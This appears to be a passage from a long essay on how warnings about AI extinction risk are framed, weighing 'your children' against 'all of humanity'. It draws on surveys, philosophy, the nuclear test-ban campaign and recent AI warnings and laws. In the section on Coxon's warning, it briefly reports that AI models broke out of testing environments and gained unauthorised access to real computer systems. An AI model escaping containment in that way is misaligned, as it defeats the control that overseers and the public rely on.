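People seem to give less weight to the size of the catastrophe when researchers ask them to choose between extinction and other problems. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies from 2022 to 2024. In one, 63 percent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. But when another study asked Americans to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

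Low estimates of the risk do not easily explain this. The median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5 percent, and the median Chinese participant at 15 percent. But the median American said the chance would have to reach 30 percent before preventing extinction became the top priority.

Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely it would have to be that everyone in the world would die before preventing it became the top priority. To make the scale plainer, they first asked half of them the same question about a city of one million people. This lowered the median answer for the world from 20 to 9.5 percent, but people's concern was still far from proportional to the number of lives. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, so someone who would make saving the city the top priority only if its destruction were certain should, in proportion,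 do the same for the world at a risk of 1 in 8,000, or about 0.01 percent.

Participants then used a scale from −3 to +3 to choose between spending on extinction risks and spending on five other issues. The group that had considered the city averaged 0.64 and the other group 0.54, a difference of 0.07 SD that could be due to chance. Participants had understood that a world is much bigger than a city, but this barely affected what they wanted governments to do.

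In another experiment, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the chance of a disaster by the harm it would do. They gave extinction no higher priority than participants who didn't get the lesson, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction was lower, at 5 percent compared with 12 percent. A campaign that tries to persuade people with large numbers may therefore prompt them to think harder about small probabilities.

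Coleman and colleagues suspect that people's priorities are fairly fixed. Public concern about AI has grown since they collected their data, so priorities may have changed, although voters still ranked the economy and healthcare highest in autumn 2026. On this evidence, leaving out the number of lives would weaken an AI warning only slightly. The experiment with the city comes close to adding that number, and it barely changed people's priorities.

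The abstract word "extinction" may also make a warning less effective. About two-thirds of the Americans in these surveys said that extinction within a hundred years would be bad, a quarter called it neither good nor bad, and about 7 percent called it good. Far fewer parents would probably call the deaths of their own children neither good nor bad. Mentioning children might make the loss clear to people who are indifferent to the end of the species, but researchers would need to test this, because some of the people who gave the neutral answer may have been imagining a gentle decline in births with no violent deaths.

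### Scale and the reader's own child

Rokia, Moussa and the eight Israeli children were strangers to the people who could help them. A parent might respond differently to a threat to their own son. Fear for him could make the parent stop thinking about everyone else, or it could make them imagine what millions of other parents would lose.

The closest evidence on kin does not clearly favour either account. *An evolutionary explanation for ineffective altruism* (2020) reports that people were more sensitive to efficacy, meaning how much good their help does, when helping themselves or their families than when giving to charity. It proposes that other people reward donors for giving but seldom for giving effectively, so donors have little reason to check. For example, a father who compares the safety ratings of car seats may give to the first charity that stops him in the street. If that habit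 carries over to politics, parents who think about their own children may check more carefully whether an AI law would work, which would be an advantage of the own-children framing. But efficacy in helping one's family is a different matter from the number of strangers at risk, and the same father could still respond identically to a thousand deaths and a million.

Small and colleagues tested something close to this question, though not intentionally. Before asking for donations, they had some participants answer questions designed to make them rely on their feelings, such as what they felt on hearing the word "baby". Others did arithmetic. The first group gave Rokia $2.34 on average, and the arithmetic group gave her $1.19. Both groups gave about $1.50 in response to the statistics. So briefly focusing on feelings, including feelings about a baby, did not reduce what people gave to the millions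 of people described by the statistics. However, the question was not about participants' own children, and the same research team's main result has since failed to replicate.

The claim that people become less sensitive to the number of lives at stake when a warning mentions their own children is therefore an inference from appeals to help strangers. A direct test would ask some parents to think about their own child and others to think about something neutral, then show each parent a disaster that kills a thousand people, a million or everyone. It would compare how steeply support for preventing the disaster rises with the death toll in the two groups. If support hardly rises among parents who thought about something neutral, thinking about a child can do little to reduce that rise.

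## Whether love of one's own child can carry the case for preventing extinction

If warning parents about their own child makes them stop thinking about everyone else, that matters only when it leads them to support a worse policy. Simple arithmetic shows when it would.

### Three policies, counted two ways

Suppose the world's governments can afford only one of three policies. Policy A, a child-safety programme, would cut every child's risk of death by one in a million. Policy B, an AI treaty, would cut the risk of human extinction by one in 10,000. Policy C, repairs to a dam above one town's schools, would cut the risk of a flood by one in 5,000. The flood would kill the town's 10,000 children. The world has about 8 billion people, including about 2 billion children.

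| Policy | Lives saved on average | Cut in risk for a child in the town | Cut in risk for a child elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: child-safety programme | 2,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| B: AI treaty | 800,000 | 100 in a million | 100 in a million |
| C: dam repairs | 2 | 200 in a million | None |

A parent in the town who counts only their own child ranks the dam first, then the treaty, then the safety programme. Someone who counts lives ranks the treaty first, then the programme, then the dam. Both put the treaty above the programme, even though the programme sounds more like a policy for children. But the parent would choose to save two lives with the dam rather than 800,000 through the treaty.

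Parents outside the town rank the policies the same way as someone counting lives, because the dam does nothing for their children. If all parents voted only for their own child's safety, the treaty would win easily. Caring only about one's own child does harm mainly when the decision-makers answer only to the town.

Even in the town, the dam comes first only because the parent leaves out adults. For households made up of a mother, her partner and one child, the treaty would prevent an average of 300 deaths per million households, and the dam 200. With two children, the policies tie at 400. An appeal to "your family" would therefore favour the treaty in the smaller household, while an appeal to "your child" would favour the dam.

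AI policy has cases like the dam. A father whose teenage son confides in a chatbot may think an age limit would protect the boy more than a limit on training runs, especially if he thinks extinction is unlikely. He could be right about his son. To win his support for the limit on training runs, a campaigner would have to convince him that extinction is more likely than he thinks, or give him a reason that goes beyond his own child.

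### Why kinship does not shorten the horizon

In evolutionary terms, declining relatedness doesn't by itself explain why parents think about one generation and no further. Relatedness, the measure in Hamilton's rule, halves with each generation, but the number of descendants can double. If everyone has two children, a person has 2ⁿ descendants in the nth generation, each with a relatedness of (1/2)ⁿ, so their combined relatedness is always 1.

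| Generation | Descendants | Relatedness of each | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Grandchildren | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Great-grandchildren | 8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Tenth generation | 1,024 | 1/1,024 | 1 |

Someone who weighed lives by kinship alone would care as much about all their tenth-generation descendants together as about their own two children. If extinction came while those children were young, descendants who were never born would make up nine-tenths of the loss over ten generations. This calculation treats never being born the same as dying, which makes sense for counting genes, but most parents don't think that way.

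The number of descendants can't keep doubling, since the 33rd generation would need more than eight billion people. Family lines overlap long before then, but someone who descends from the same ancestor by two routes inherits a share through each, so each generation's total share stays the same on average. If families are smaller, with 1.4 children per person, each generation's total is 30 percent lower than the last, but grandchildren and later generations still make up 70 percent of the sum across all generations.

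*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a different result for genes. It calculates how heavily people would discount the future if death and extinction were the only reasons to do so. A family of constant size discounts only for extinction, because each birth makes up for a death. A "selfish gene" discounts more steeply. The difference seems to come from how the paper counts births. Its model replaces each person who dies with one birth and counts that birth as slightly less than half a genome, so the lineage shrinks. But in a stable population each person has two children on average, each carrying half of that person's genome, so the lineage doesn't shrink.

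Growiec and Prettner's main conclusion is that people who come to believe in extinction have less reason to invest in the future, because having children offers some insurance against one's own death but none against extinction. A benefit 50 years away keeps about 61 percent of its value if the risk is 1 percent a year, and about 36 percent if it is 2 percent. They suggest that only believing that a particular measure would work could counteract this loss of incentive. Their argument is mathematical and includes no data on how people react to warnings, but it is another reason to pair a warning about a child with a workable request.

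If kinship doesn't explain the short horizon, attention and feeling probably do. A mother knows her son but knows nothing about her descendants in 2300. Evolution could give her strong feelings about a child she can feed and protect, but her ancestors could do little for relatives ten generations ahead. The words "your children" direct her attention to the top row of the table, so a speaker who wants her to think about the other rows has to mention them.

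### When the danger is close

Campaigners may not need those other rows if AI could kill people who are already alive. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) made this case in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, arguing against leading with longtermism, the view that society should do much more to protect future generations. He cited a forecast that gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052, so anyone under about 50 had a personal reason to worry, whatever they thought about the year 30,000. He suggested telling people that AI might kill "you and everyone you know". He deliberately did not build this pitch around the listener's children, so it uses neither the own-children framing nor the humanity framing.

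Alexander also doubted that counting future people often changes what anyone should do. To find a case where it does, he had to invent a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1 percent chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, both options are equivalent to saving 100 million lives. Only someone who counts future generations has a reason to prefer preventing the war.

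He argued that real choices are rarely so close. He estimated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth the lives of 7,000 people alive today, which an effective charity could save for $30 million. At that cost per life, the AI treaty in the example would be worth about $3.4 billion, without counting anyone not yet born.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley support the argument with the cost-benefit method that American agencies apply to road safety. The method starts from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one death on average.

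Shulman and Thornley propose spending up to $400 billion over ten years on preventing pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They judge that this would cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points, which amounts to 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7 percent. About 80 percent of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive. Their share of the benefit, roughly $517 billion, exceeds the cost by itself.

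The weakest number is the 0.1 points, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. AI safety and governance also accounts for no more than $10 billion of the spending. But on the same cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion on AI would pay for itself if it cut the risk of such a catastrophe by only about one in 65,000.

Love of one's own child can therefore justify voting for expensive prevention, but it is a much weaker reason to campaign for it, as the arithmetic of a single letter to a legislator showed. Shulman and Thornley make the same point and expect people who care about strangers or future generations to do most of the campaigning. A campaign could use "your children" to win votes and still need other reasons to recruit its organisers.

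### What the near-term argument leaves out

The argument is weaker if the risk is small. One commenter on Alexander's essay considered a one-in-1,000 chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe in the next 30 years. By Shulman and Thornley's figures, an average American's risk of dying in a road accident over ten years is slightly higher. A parent thinking only of their child might reasonably give AI no more attention than road safety. Someone who also counted the future generations that extinction would prevent could still put AI first.

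Some measures protect humanity's future while doing almost nothing for a particular child. Shulman and Thornley give the example of refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation, but most parents would expect their children to be outside. Refuges matter to people who agree with Parfit that a catastrophe that kills everyone would be far worse than one that kills 99 percent. Shulman and Thornley suggest funding refuges by persuading people of their moral value. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 each, that would raise $1.65 billion a year.

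In a reply to Alexander, the philosopher William MacAskill warned against winning support for a means but not for the goal. People who give up beef for their health may eat more chicken, which doesn't help a campaigner who cares about animals. Likewise, people who join a campaign because AI might kill them soon could leave if progress slows. Others might decide that AI would benefit them so much that the risk was worth taking.

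MacAskill also thought it hard to guess which message would appeal more. He listed the three best-performing messages from tests by Rethink Priorities, and two mentioned children. One warned of "the odds that your children or grandchildren will face" a serious threat, and the other described a good future for "the children of their children". This is a hint that people like to hear about descendants beyond their own children. But neither message was about AI, and MacAskill described no version that replaced the children with humanity, so the mention of children may not be why the messages did well.

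In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) shows that concern for living people can justify accepting a very high risk of extinction. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone alive will eventually die without radical medical progress. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left, and successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. Launching it immediately then increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 percent. For a child with 75 years left, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 95 percent.

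This model allows only an immediate launch or none at all. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the danger, the best delay is usually a few years, though a very high risk can justify a longer one. Giving less weight to very distant years of life also favours more caution. He says his results do not by themselves imply particular policies.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out people's concern for future generations and never asks whether people consent to the gamble. He expects most people to refuse even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. That seems right about most parents of healthy children. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, and parents are unlikely to take more risks with a daughter's life than with their own.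 But love of a child favours caution about AI only when AI is the greatest threat to that child, and a parent whose daughter has an incurable disease might well want the technology sooner.

Bostrom writes that a grandmother may want a slower AI launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want a faster one for hers, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. A warning about "your children" appeals only to the older person's concern for the younger, so it favours delay more than family love as a whole does.

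### Is it wrong to put one's own child first?

Philosophers disagree about whether partiality, giving more weight to people close to oneself, needs correcting. In 1972, Peter Singer argued that anyone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even if it muddies their clothes. He held that distance makes no moral difference, so people also ought to save children dying in other countries if they can do so without giving up anything comparably important. On this view, a parent who chose the dam over the treaty would be hard to defend.

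The step from one child to all children is the disputed part of the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams* cites it as a classic example of moving from a particular obligation to a general one, but also shows that an impartial thinker can begin with a single child. Singer starts with a child whom nobody would abandon and asks readers to apply the same concern more widely. Someone warning about AI could do the same by asking a father what he would do to save his daughter, then reminding him that every other parent faces the same danger.

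Williams, a British philosopher, thought that ethical life was too untidy for any system to capture, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006). In his best-known example, a man can rescue only one of two people in danger, and one of them is his wife. If the man first reasons that morality permits husbands to save their wives in such situations, Williams thought, he has had "one thought too many". His wife might reasonably hope that he would save her simply because she was his wife. By the same reasoning, a mother who supports an AI law to save her son does not also need a theory that permits her to favour him.

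Williams's husband is acting for himself, but a voter or legislator helps decide for millions of people. A minister who chose the dam because his own son lived below it would be abusing his office, however natural his motive. The treaty doesn't raise this problem, because it would reduce the risk to his son and to everyone else equally. That makes it easier to defend Yudkowsky's hope that politicians will act once they fear for "their own kids".

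Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, adds a reason to prevent extinction that does not depend on having children. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He expects them to feel profound dismay and to lose interest in much of what they do now. A cancer researcher, for example, would have less reason to look for a cure that might take decades to find and that patients could use only briefly. If he is right, much of the meaning in people's lives depends on others living on after them.

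Scheffler temporarily sets aside the deaths of loved ones because, he says, that prospect would horrify people even if everyone else survived, and the horror may be strong enough to hide their other reactions. This is a serious concern about the own-children framing, since a father picturing his daughter's death may not notice that he also cares whether anyone will sing the songs he knows or finish the work he began.

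In the book that grew out of the lectures, Scheffler went further and claimed that the arrival of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival and that of the people we love. His evidence is that nobody considers the eventual death of everyone now alive a catastrophe, but we would consider it a catastrophe if humanity became infertile, as in the novel *The Children of Men*.

Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, argues that this comparison is a fallacy. A traveller crossing a desert with a dozen apples and a dozen oranges can survive losing the apples, but will die if the oranges are then lost too. That doesn't show that oranges are worth more than apples, because the same would be true if the oranges were lost first. In the infertility story, everyone alive will die and nobody will replace them, so our horror at both facts together can't show which one matters more.

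Hiller also points out that people in the novel hoard goods because no younger generation will look after them in old age, which is a selfish reason for despair. He recommends that philosophers turn to social science. Schubert and colleagues' survey supports a modest version of Scheffler's view, because British adults were much more likely to find extinction uniquely bad when it came through sterility than when it came through deaths. Many people evidently care about future strangers, even if not more than about their own children.

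### Whether an impartial speaker can appeal to a parent's love

Suppose a campaigner who thinks every life counts equally tells a father, "AI could kill your daughter." The campaigner believes that this could happen and that it would be terrible. The warning doesn't imply that her death would be worse than a stranger's. People often give others reasons that are not their own main reasons. For example, a doctor who wants to reduce the burden on hospitals can honestly tell a smoker that he may miss his granddaughter's wedding.

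The appeal becomes dishonest when the speaker hides a conflict between the two sets of reasons. Suppose the campaigner wants to delay superintelligence for a century, mostly for the sake of people not yet born, and the father's daughter has a disease that advanced AI might cure. If the campaigner mentions the danger to her but leaves out the cure she might miss, the father will misunderstand what the policy means for her, even though he has heard nothing false. The campaigner should also answer truthfully if the father asks why they do this work.

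Alexander accepts part of this. He writes that philosophers whose real motive is the long-term future should say so, but he prefers to talk to everyone else about the danger to people alive now. One commenter thought it more honest to be open about both the moral view and the estimate of the risk.

Shulman and Thornley address the suspicion that such campaigners would later demand far more than they had admitted. They argue that longtermists should commit to asking governments only for measures that citizens' own interests and moral commitments justify. A campaigner who keeps that promise can appeal to parents' love without using it to win support for sacrifices that parents would reject. Listeners can read the bill and judge whether it serves their children, even though they can't easily check whether the campaigner means to keep the promise.

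### When the appeal becomes manipulation

Mentioning a listener's child is manipulative if it bypasses their judgement, by relying on a false belief or on fear that stops them from weighing the evidence and the drawbacks of acting. Causing fear is not enough to make it manipulative, though critics may still say it is. The appeal informs the listener's judgement if it draws attention to something true and relevant, and would be as persuasive once they knew the evidence and why the speaker had chosen those words.

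Suppose a speaker thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI will kill everyone within twenty years. The speaker could tell a mother, "AI could kill your daughter, along with everyone else. I think the chance is about 5 percent, and this bill would make companies test for the danger." The mother then knows enough to ask where the 5 percent comes from, and to reject the bill if she thinks the tests would be useless.

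The speaker could instead say, "AI will kill your daughter before she leaves school." This overstates the speaker's own estimate at least twentyfold. A mother who believed it might stop saving for her daughter's education or support an emergency law she would otherwise consider tyrannical. If she later learned the real estimate, the sentence would persuade her much less, and she might distrust the next warning even if it was accurate.

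"AI could kill your daughter" falls between these. It is true if there is any real risk, but "could" covers both one chance in a billion and one in two. The mother may also infer that her daughter is in special danger. Adding "along with everyone else" corrects that impression, and giving a rough probability, or admitting that experts disagree widely, helps with the vagueness of "could". A slogan has little room for these additions, so it may need a leaflet or a conversation to support it.

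Fear alone does not show that an appeal has bypassed judgement. According to Scheffler, valuing something partly means being prone to feel emotions about it and seeing those emotions as deserved. A parent who calmly accepted a 5 percent chance of their child's death would seem not to have understood it. Fear can still crowd out other considerations, including the drawbacks of the proposed law, so a speaker who frightens parents should give them time and information before asking them to sign anything. Appeals to all of humanity can overwhelm judgement too. A speaker who multiplies a tiny probability by millions of billions of future lives can make almost any sacrifice look reasonable to a listener who cannot check the numbers.

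The phrase "your children" may suggest to listeners without children that parents have more at stake, although the treaty in the example would cut a childless woman's own risk of death by the same 100 in a million. It may also hurt people who have lost a child or could not have one, without telling them anything they need to know. The phrase applies to nearly everyone at a school meeting, but many of the people who pass a billboard have no children. Alexander's "you and everyone you know" would apply to all of them.

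## Campaigns and laws argued in children's name

Campaigners have warned the public about extinction since the first hydrogen bombs, using both the "your children" and "all of humanity" framings. These campaigns are case reports that don't isolate the effect of the wording, because several appeals usually ran at once, amid crises and elections, and nobody randomly assigned the framings to different cities.

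### Milk, teeth and the test ban

On 9 July 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented a manifesto in London that he, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists had signed. It warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race and appealed to readers as members of a species. But Russell doubted that this appeal would be enough, and the manifesto also gives a reason to mention readers' own families. He wrote that the word "mankind" feels "vague and abstract", and that people hardly realise the danger is to themselves, their children and their grandchildren, "not only to a dimly apprehended humanity".

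The later campaign against nuclear tests concerned a harm to children that scientists could measure. Explosions in the atmosphere scattered strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body treats like calcium. It fell on pasture, passed through cows into milk, and settled in growing bones and teeth. At the end of 1958, a citizens' committee in St. Louis began asking families for their children's baby teeth, and by 1970 it had about 320,000. Louise Reiss, the physician who ran the survey, published the first results in *Science* in November 1961, showing that strontium-90 had risen among children born in the early 1950s. The most alarming result was a roughly fiftyfold rise between children born in 1950 and those born in 1963, but it came too late to influence the 1963 test ban treaty because the younger group did not start losing teeth until about 1969.

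On 1 November 1961, a new group called Women Strike for Peace organised a one-day walkout from homes and jobs in about 60 American cities. The organisers put the turnout at 50,000. The women presented themselves as ordinary mothers. Their slogans included "Pure Milk, Not Poison" and "End the Arms Race, Not the Human Race", so the movement used both framings.

In April 1962, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) ran a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times*. It showed Benjamin Spock, whose childcare manual was in millions of American homes, frowning down at a small girl under the headline "Dr. Spock is worried". Spock wrote that the damage to children would grow as nuclear tests multiplied. The advertisement was not strictly an appeal about readers' own children, because Spock was writing about children everywhere and readers did not know the girl. Any effect may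 also have been due to Spock himself, since parents already trusted him on childcare.

In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Amy Swerdlow, who belonged to Women Strike for Peace and later wrote its history, cites President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who gave the women, SANE and the chemist Linus Pauling more credit for moving Kennedy towards a treaty than he gave the government's own arms-control officials. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a history of the worldwide disarmament movement, also thinks public pressure mattered a great deal. The manifesto contributed less directly, by leading to the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists met from 1957 onwards and discussed, among other things, how to detect secret tests. The tooth survey gave campaigners and senators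 evidence to cite, but so did the government's own measurements of milk.

Other historians give more weight to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and to both governments' wish to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. These accounts are hard to test against each other because no one can observe what would have happened in 1963 without the mothers' campaign.

Kennedy used both arguments when he presented the treaty on television. He conceded that the number of children harmed by fallout might seem statistically small, but said that children and grandchildren were "not merely statistics toward which we can be indifferent". He also warned that a nuclear war could kill more than 300 million people in under an hour.

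The campaign for a nuclear test ban is a poor precedent for telling parents that AI could kill their children. Strontium-90 was already in the milk, so parents did not have to accept a forecast, and stopping the tests was an obvious remedy because fallout would then decline. In the two-by-two design for AI messages, strontium-90 in milk would count as a present harm to children. The closest counterpart today is the campaign over chatbots and teenagers.

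Later events were less encouraging for anyone who hopes that protecting children will lead to protection from catastrophe. The treaty largely solved the problem of fallout, but testing continued underground, and the world's stock of warheads roughly doubled by the mid-1980s. The historian Paul Boyer described the years after 1963 as a move from activism to apathy about nuclear weapons. He thought this was partly because the treaty made people feel the danger had receded, and partly because the Vietnam War drew away many of the same activists. The superpowers did agree a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968 and limits on missiles in 1972. The test ban may have made those agreements easier to reach, but neither depended on parents protesting about fallout in milk.

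### Climate scientists speaking as mothers

The Potential Energy Coalition, a non-profit marketing group, runs Science Moms, an American advertising campaign in which climate scientists who are mothers talk to other mothers about their children's future. The campaign began in January 2021 with a reported budget of $10 million. No independent trial seems to have compared mothers who saw the advertisements with similar mothers who did not, so the campaign's effect on support for climate policy is unknown.

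The coalition's 2023 report *Later Is Too Late*, produced with partners including researchers at Yale, supports its approach. The report surveyed nearly 60,000 people in 23 countries, and respondents chose protecting the planet for the next generation as a reason for climate action about 12 times as often as creating jobs. But Potential Energy has a stake in the result, and people are not always good at predicting what will persuade them. "The next generation" is also as close to "all of humanity" as it is to "your children". The survey does show that creating jobs can be a much less popular reason than protecting the next generation for acting on climate change, although jobs came first in Trippenbach and colleagues' survey about AI.

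Campaigns like this can be properly evaluated. In 2021, Goldberg, Gustafson and colleagues reported a field experiment that aimed a month of online videos about climate change at Republicans in two congressional districts. Republicans' understanding that climate change is real, human-caused and harmful rose by several percentage points. The speakers included Katharine Hayhoe, an evangelical Christian and one of the Science Moms. The videos relied on speakers whom conservatives might trust, and the experiment did not vary whose lives they described as at stake. If Science Moms works, the reason could likewise be that mothers trust other mothers.

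### The warning that spread furthest

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes him as writing that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also warned that some people who work on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. His posts soon had over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Even allowing for repeat views, few warnings about AI are likely to have reached a larger audience.

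The phrase that made the headlines was about "our lives", meaning those of the writer and his readers, which is closer to Scott Alexander's "you and everyone you know" than to "your children" or "all of humanity". Coverage soon made the scale explicit, as in the Tom's Guide headline *How AI 'Could kill us all'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on keeping AI under control, then backed Coxon publicly, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent and said that Anthropic still had no plan for controlling superintelligence.

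A warning can spread without mentioning children, but Coxon and Hubinger had advantages unrelated to whom they named as victims. Both had worked inside a company that was building the technology, and Coxon was leaving his job over it. The timing also helped, because OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that summer that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. "Gambling with our lives" is also an accusation, like the strongest messages in the *UK Compass* dial tests. A stranger who posted the same sentence would probably have reached a few hundred people.

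Unlike outsiders, insiders who warn about AI may also be suspected of promoting their company. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, and Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's post for a blunder or an advertisement for the power of the company's products. Coxon said his warning was not a "marketing stunt". Mentioning children would hardly have reduced this suspicion, and might have made the posts look more calculated.

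Reach is not the same as persuasion, either. Two months later, voters still put the economy and healthcare first.

### A mother reads the news

*Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), published by CNN on 28 September, describes how Molly Kinder saw the warnings on her phone in Washington as she walked home from her children's elementary school. Kinder, a mother of three, is a former Brookings researcher who had started an organisation focused on AI's effects on jobs. She stopped a block from the door where she had just hugged her four-year-old. "I immediately reacted to it as a mother", she told CNN, and she cleared her schedule.

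Kinder was reading posts about human extinction, and she thought of her children without a campaigner prompting her. If most parents do the same, "your children" adds little to a warning about everyone, which fits the weak results for own-child messages on climate change. But Kinder had just left her children at school, which is a very strong reminder of being a parent. A parent who read the same posts at work might not have thought of their children.

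One interview can't show which kind of parent is more common, and reporters look for people with striking reactions. Kinder also already knew a lot about AI, so she may have found the danger easier to believe than most parents would. The report is better evidence about news coverage. Its headline, about whether AI could end humanity before children grow up, shows that within three weeks a warning about "our lives" had become one about parents' own children, with a deadline. In future studies comparing the two framings, many American parents will already have seen both.

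### "Everything we love"

In November, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, began a public campaign called *Do not accept*. Its website imitates an app's terms and conditions, listing things that AI companies have supposedly signed visitors up for, including "You accept that this will very likely kill everyone". Visitors can add their names to a refusal. The link's preview image is a close-up of a girl's eye, so the campaign pairs text about humanity with a picture of a child the viewer doesn't know.

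*rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026), a post on LessWrong, says the accompanying film warns that superintelligence threatens "everything we love". The phrase mentions neither children nor humanity, so parents can take it to mean their children, and people without children can take it to mean a partner, a dog or a stretch of coast. It doesn't imply that parents have more to lose. Its weakness is that viewers have to imagine for themselves what is under threat.

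rcc supported an emotional appeal but thought that this one was attached to the wrong point. The film encourages viewers to feel that extinction would be terrible, then asks them to oppose superintelligence. Most people agree with the first part already. What they lack is a reason to think that superintelligence would cause extinction, and rcc noted that the film gives none and that even the website does not define the word. An advertisement saying "AI could kill your children" would have exactly the same gap. rcc may overstate how far people agree about extinction, though, and a film about what people love might reach some of the Americans who were indifferent to it in Coleman and colleagues' surveys.

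Other users defended the film. Caleb Biddulph argued that many people already distrust AI companies, know the idea of murderous machines from *The Terminator*, and prefer to feel something before they hear the arguments. rcc replied that most people's idea of AI comes from bad helpdesk chatbots. Seth Herd thought any advertising was better than none, because silence suggests that few people care. All of them were guessing, and LessWrong users are unlikely to be typical of a cinema audience. MIRI would learn more by comparing towns where the film was shown with towns where it was not.

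A visitor who checks the website's first source will find a weaker claim than the website makes, which is another problem that naming different victims would not solve. The website's first evidence that AI "will very likely kill everyone" is the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. The signatories agreed that the risk should be a global priority, which someone could believe at odds of one in a hundred. Even Hubinger's figure of over 10 percent within a decade is far from "very likely". MIRI's staff sincerely hold the stronger view, so they are not misleading anyone about their own beliefs.

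MIRI's request to supporters better addresses the problem that one parent's effort makes almost no difference. On its action page, MIRI invites people to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others also pledge. A father who would feel foolish taking a day off to stand in a crowd of forty can sign without that worry.

At least one group has won support from many legislators, a different audience from the public, by talking about extinction. ControlAI, a campaign organisation, reports that it has briefed over 300 lawmakers in four countries since November 2024 and that more than 100 British lawmakers support its campaign on extinction risk, about 7 percent of the roughly 1,450 members of the two Houses of Parliament. These figures are self-reported, and supporting a campaign is a much smaller commitment for a politician than voting for a law. Still, a private briefing leaves time to explain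 the danger, which may matter more than whether the briefer mentions the lawmaker's children.

### What has become law

Laws are the best test of whether campaigns get results, and at first sight campaigns about children have done far better than campaigns about humanity, which have not got superintelligence banned anywhere. Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, after teenage girls described what it was like when classmates spread fake nude pictures of them. Later that year, California passed a law aimed specifically at companion chatbots. Sewell Setzer's bereaved mother campaigned for it, whereas campaigners against extinction have no bereaved parents who can testify at hearings.

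The closest thing to a ban is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, described in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). The bill would permanently prohibit any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and some violations would carry prison terms of up to 20 years. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. Cappelletti thinks it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Sanders's argument was about losing control of something smarter than people and about the future of humanity, rather than about anyone's children.

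A fuller list makes the contrast between children and humanity less clear.

| Measure | Main concern | What it would do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (federal) | Fake and stolen intimate images | Makes platforms remove them | Law, May 2025 |
| California SB 243 | Chatbots and minors | Requires suicide protocols and reminders that the chatbot is not human | Law, October 2025 |
| California AB 1064 | Chatbots and minors | Would have kept many companion chatbots from minors | Vetoed, October 2025 |
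| California SB 53 | Catastrophe | Makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Law, September 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Catastrophe | Would have required safeguards and the ability to shut models down | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophe | Similar to SB 53 | Law, December 2025 |
| Sanders–Casar bill (federal) | Catastrophe | Would ban superintelligence | Proposed, September 2026 |

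In California, the governor signed a mild law and vetoed a strict one on both AI catastrophe and children's use of chatbots. He signed the catastrophe law two weeks before the chatbot law, so the chatbot law cannot have opened the way for it. How much a law demands of AI companies seems to have mattered at least as much as whom it protects. One governor's decisions are a small sample, but they give reason to doubt that the word "children" explains why an age limit for chatbots does better than a ban on superintelligence. The ban would face enormous opposition even if every speech for it mentioned voters' own children.

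### Child safety and the power of the states

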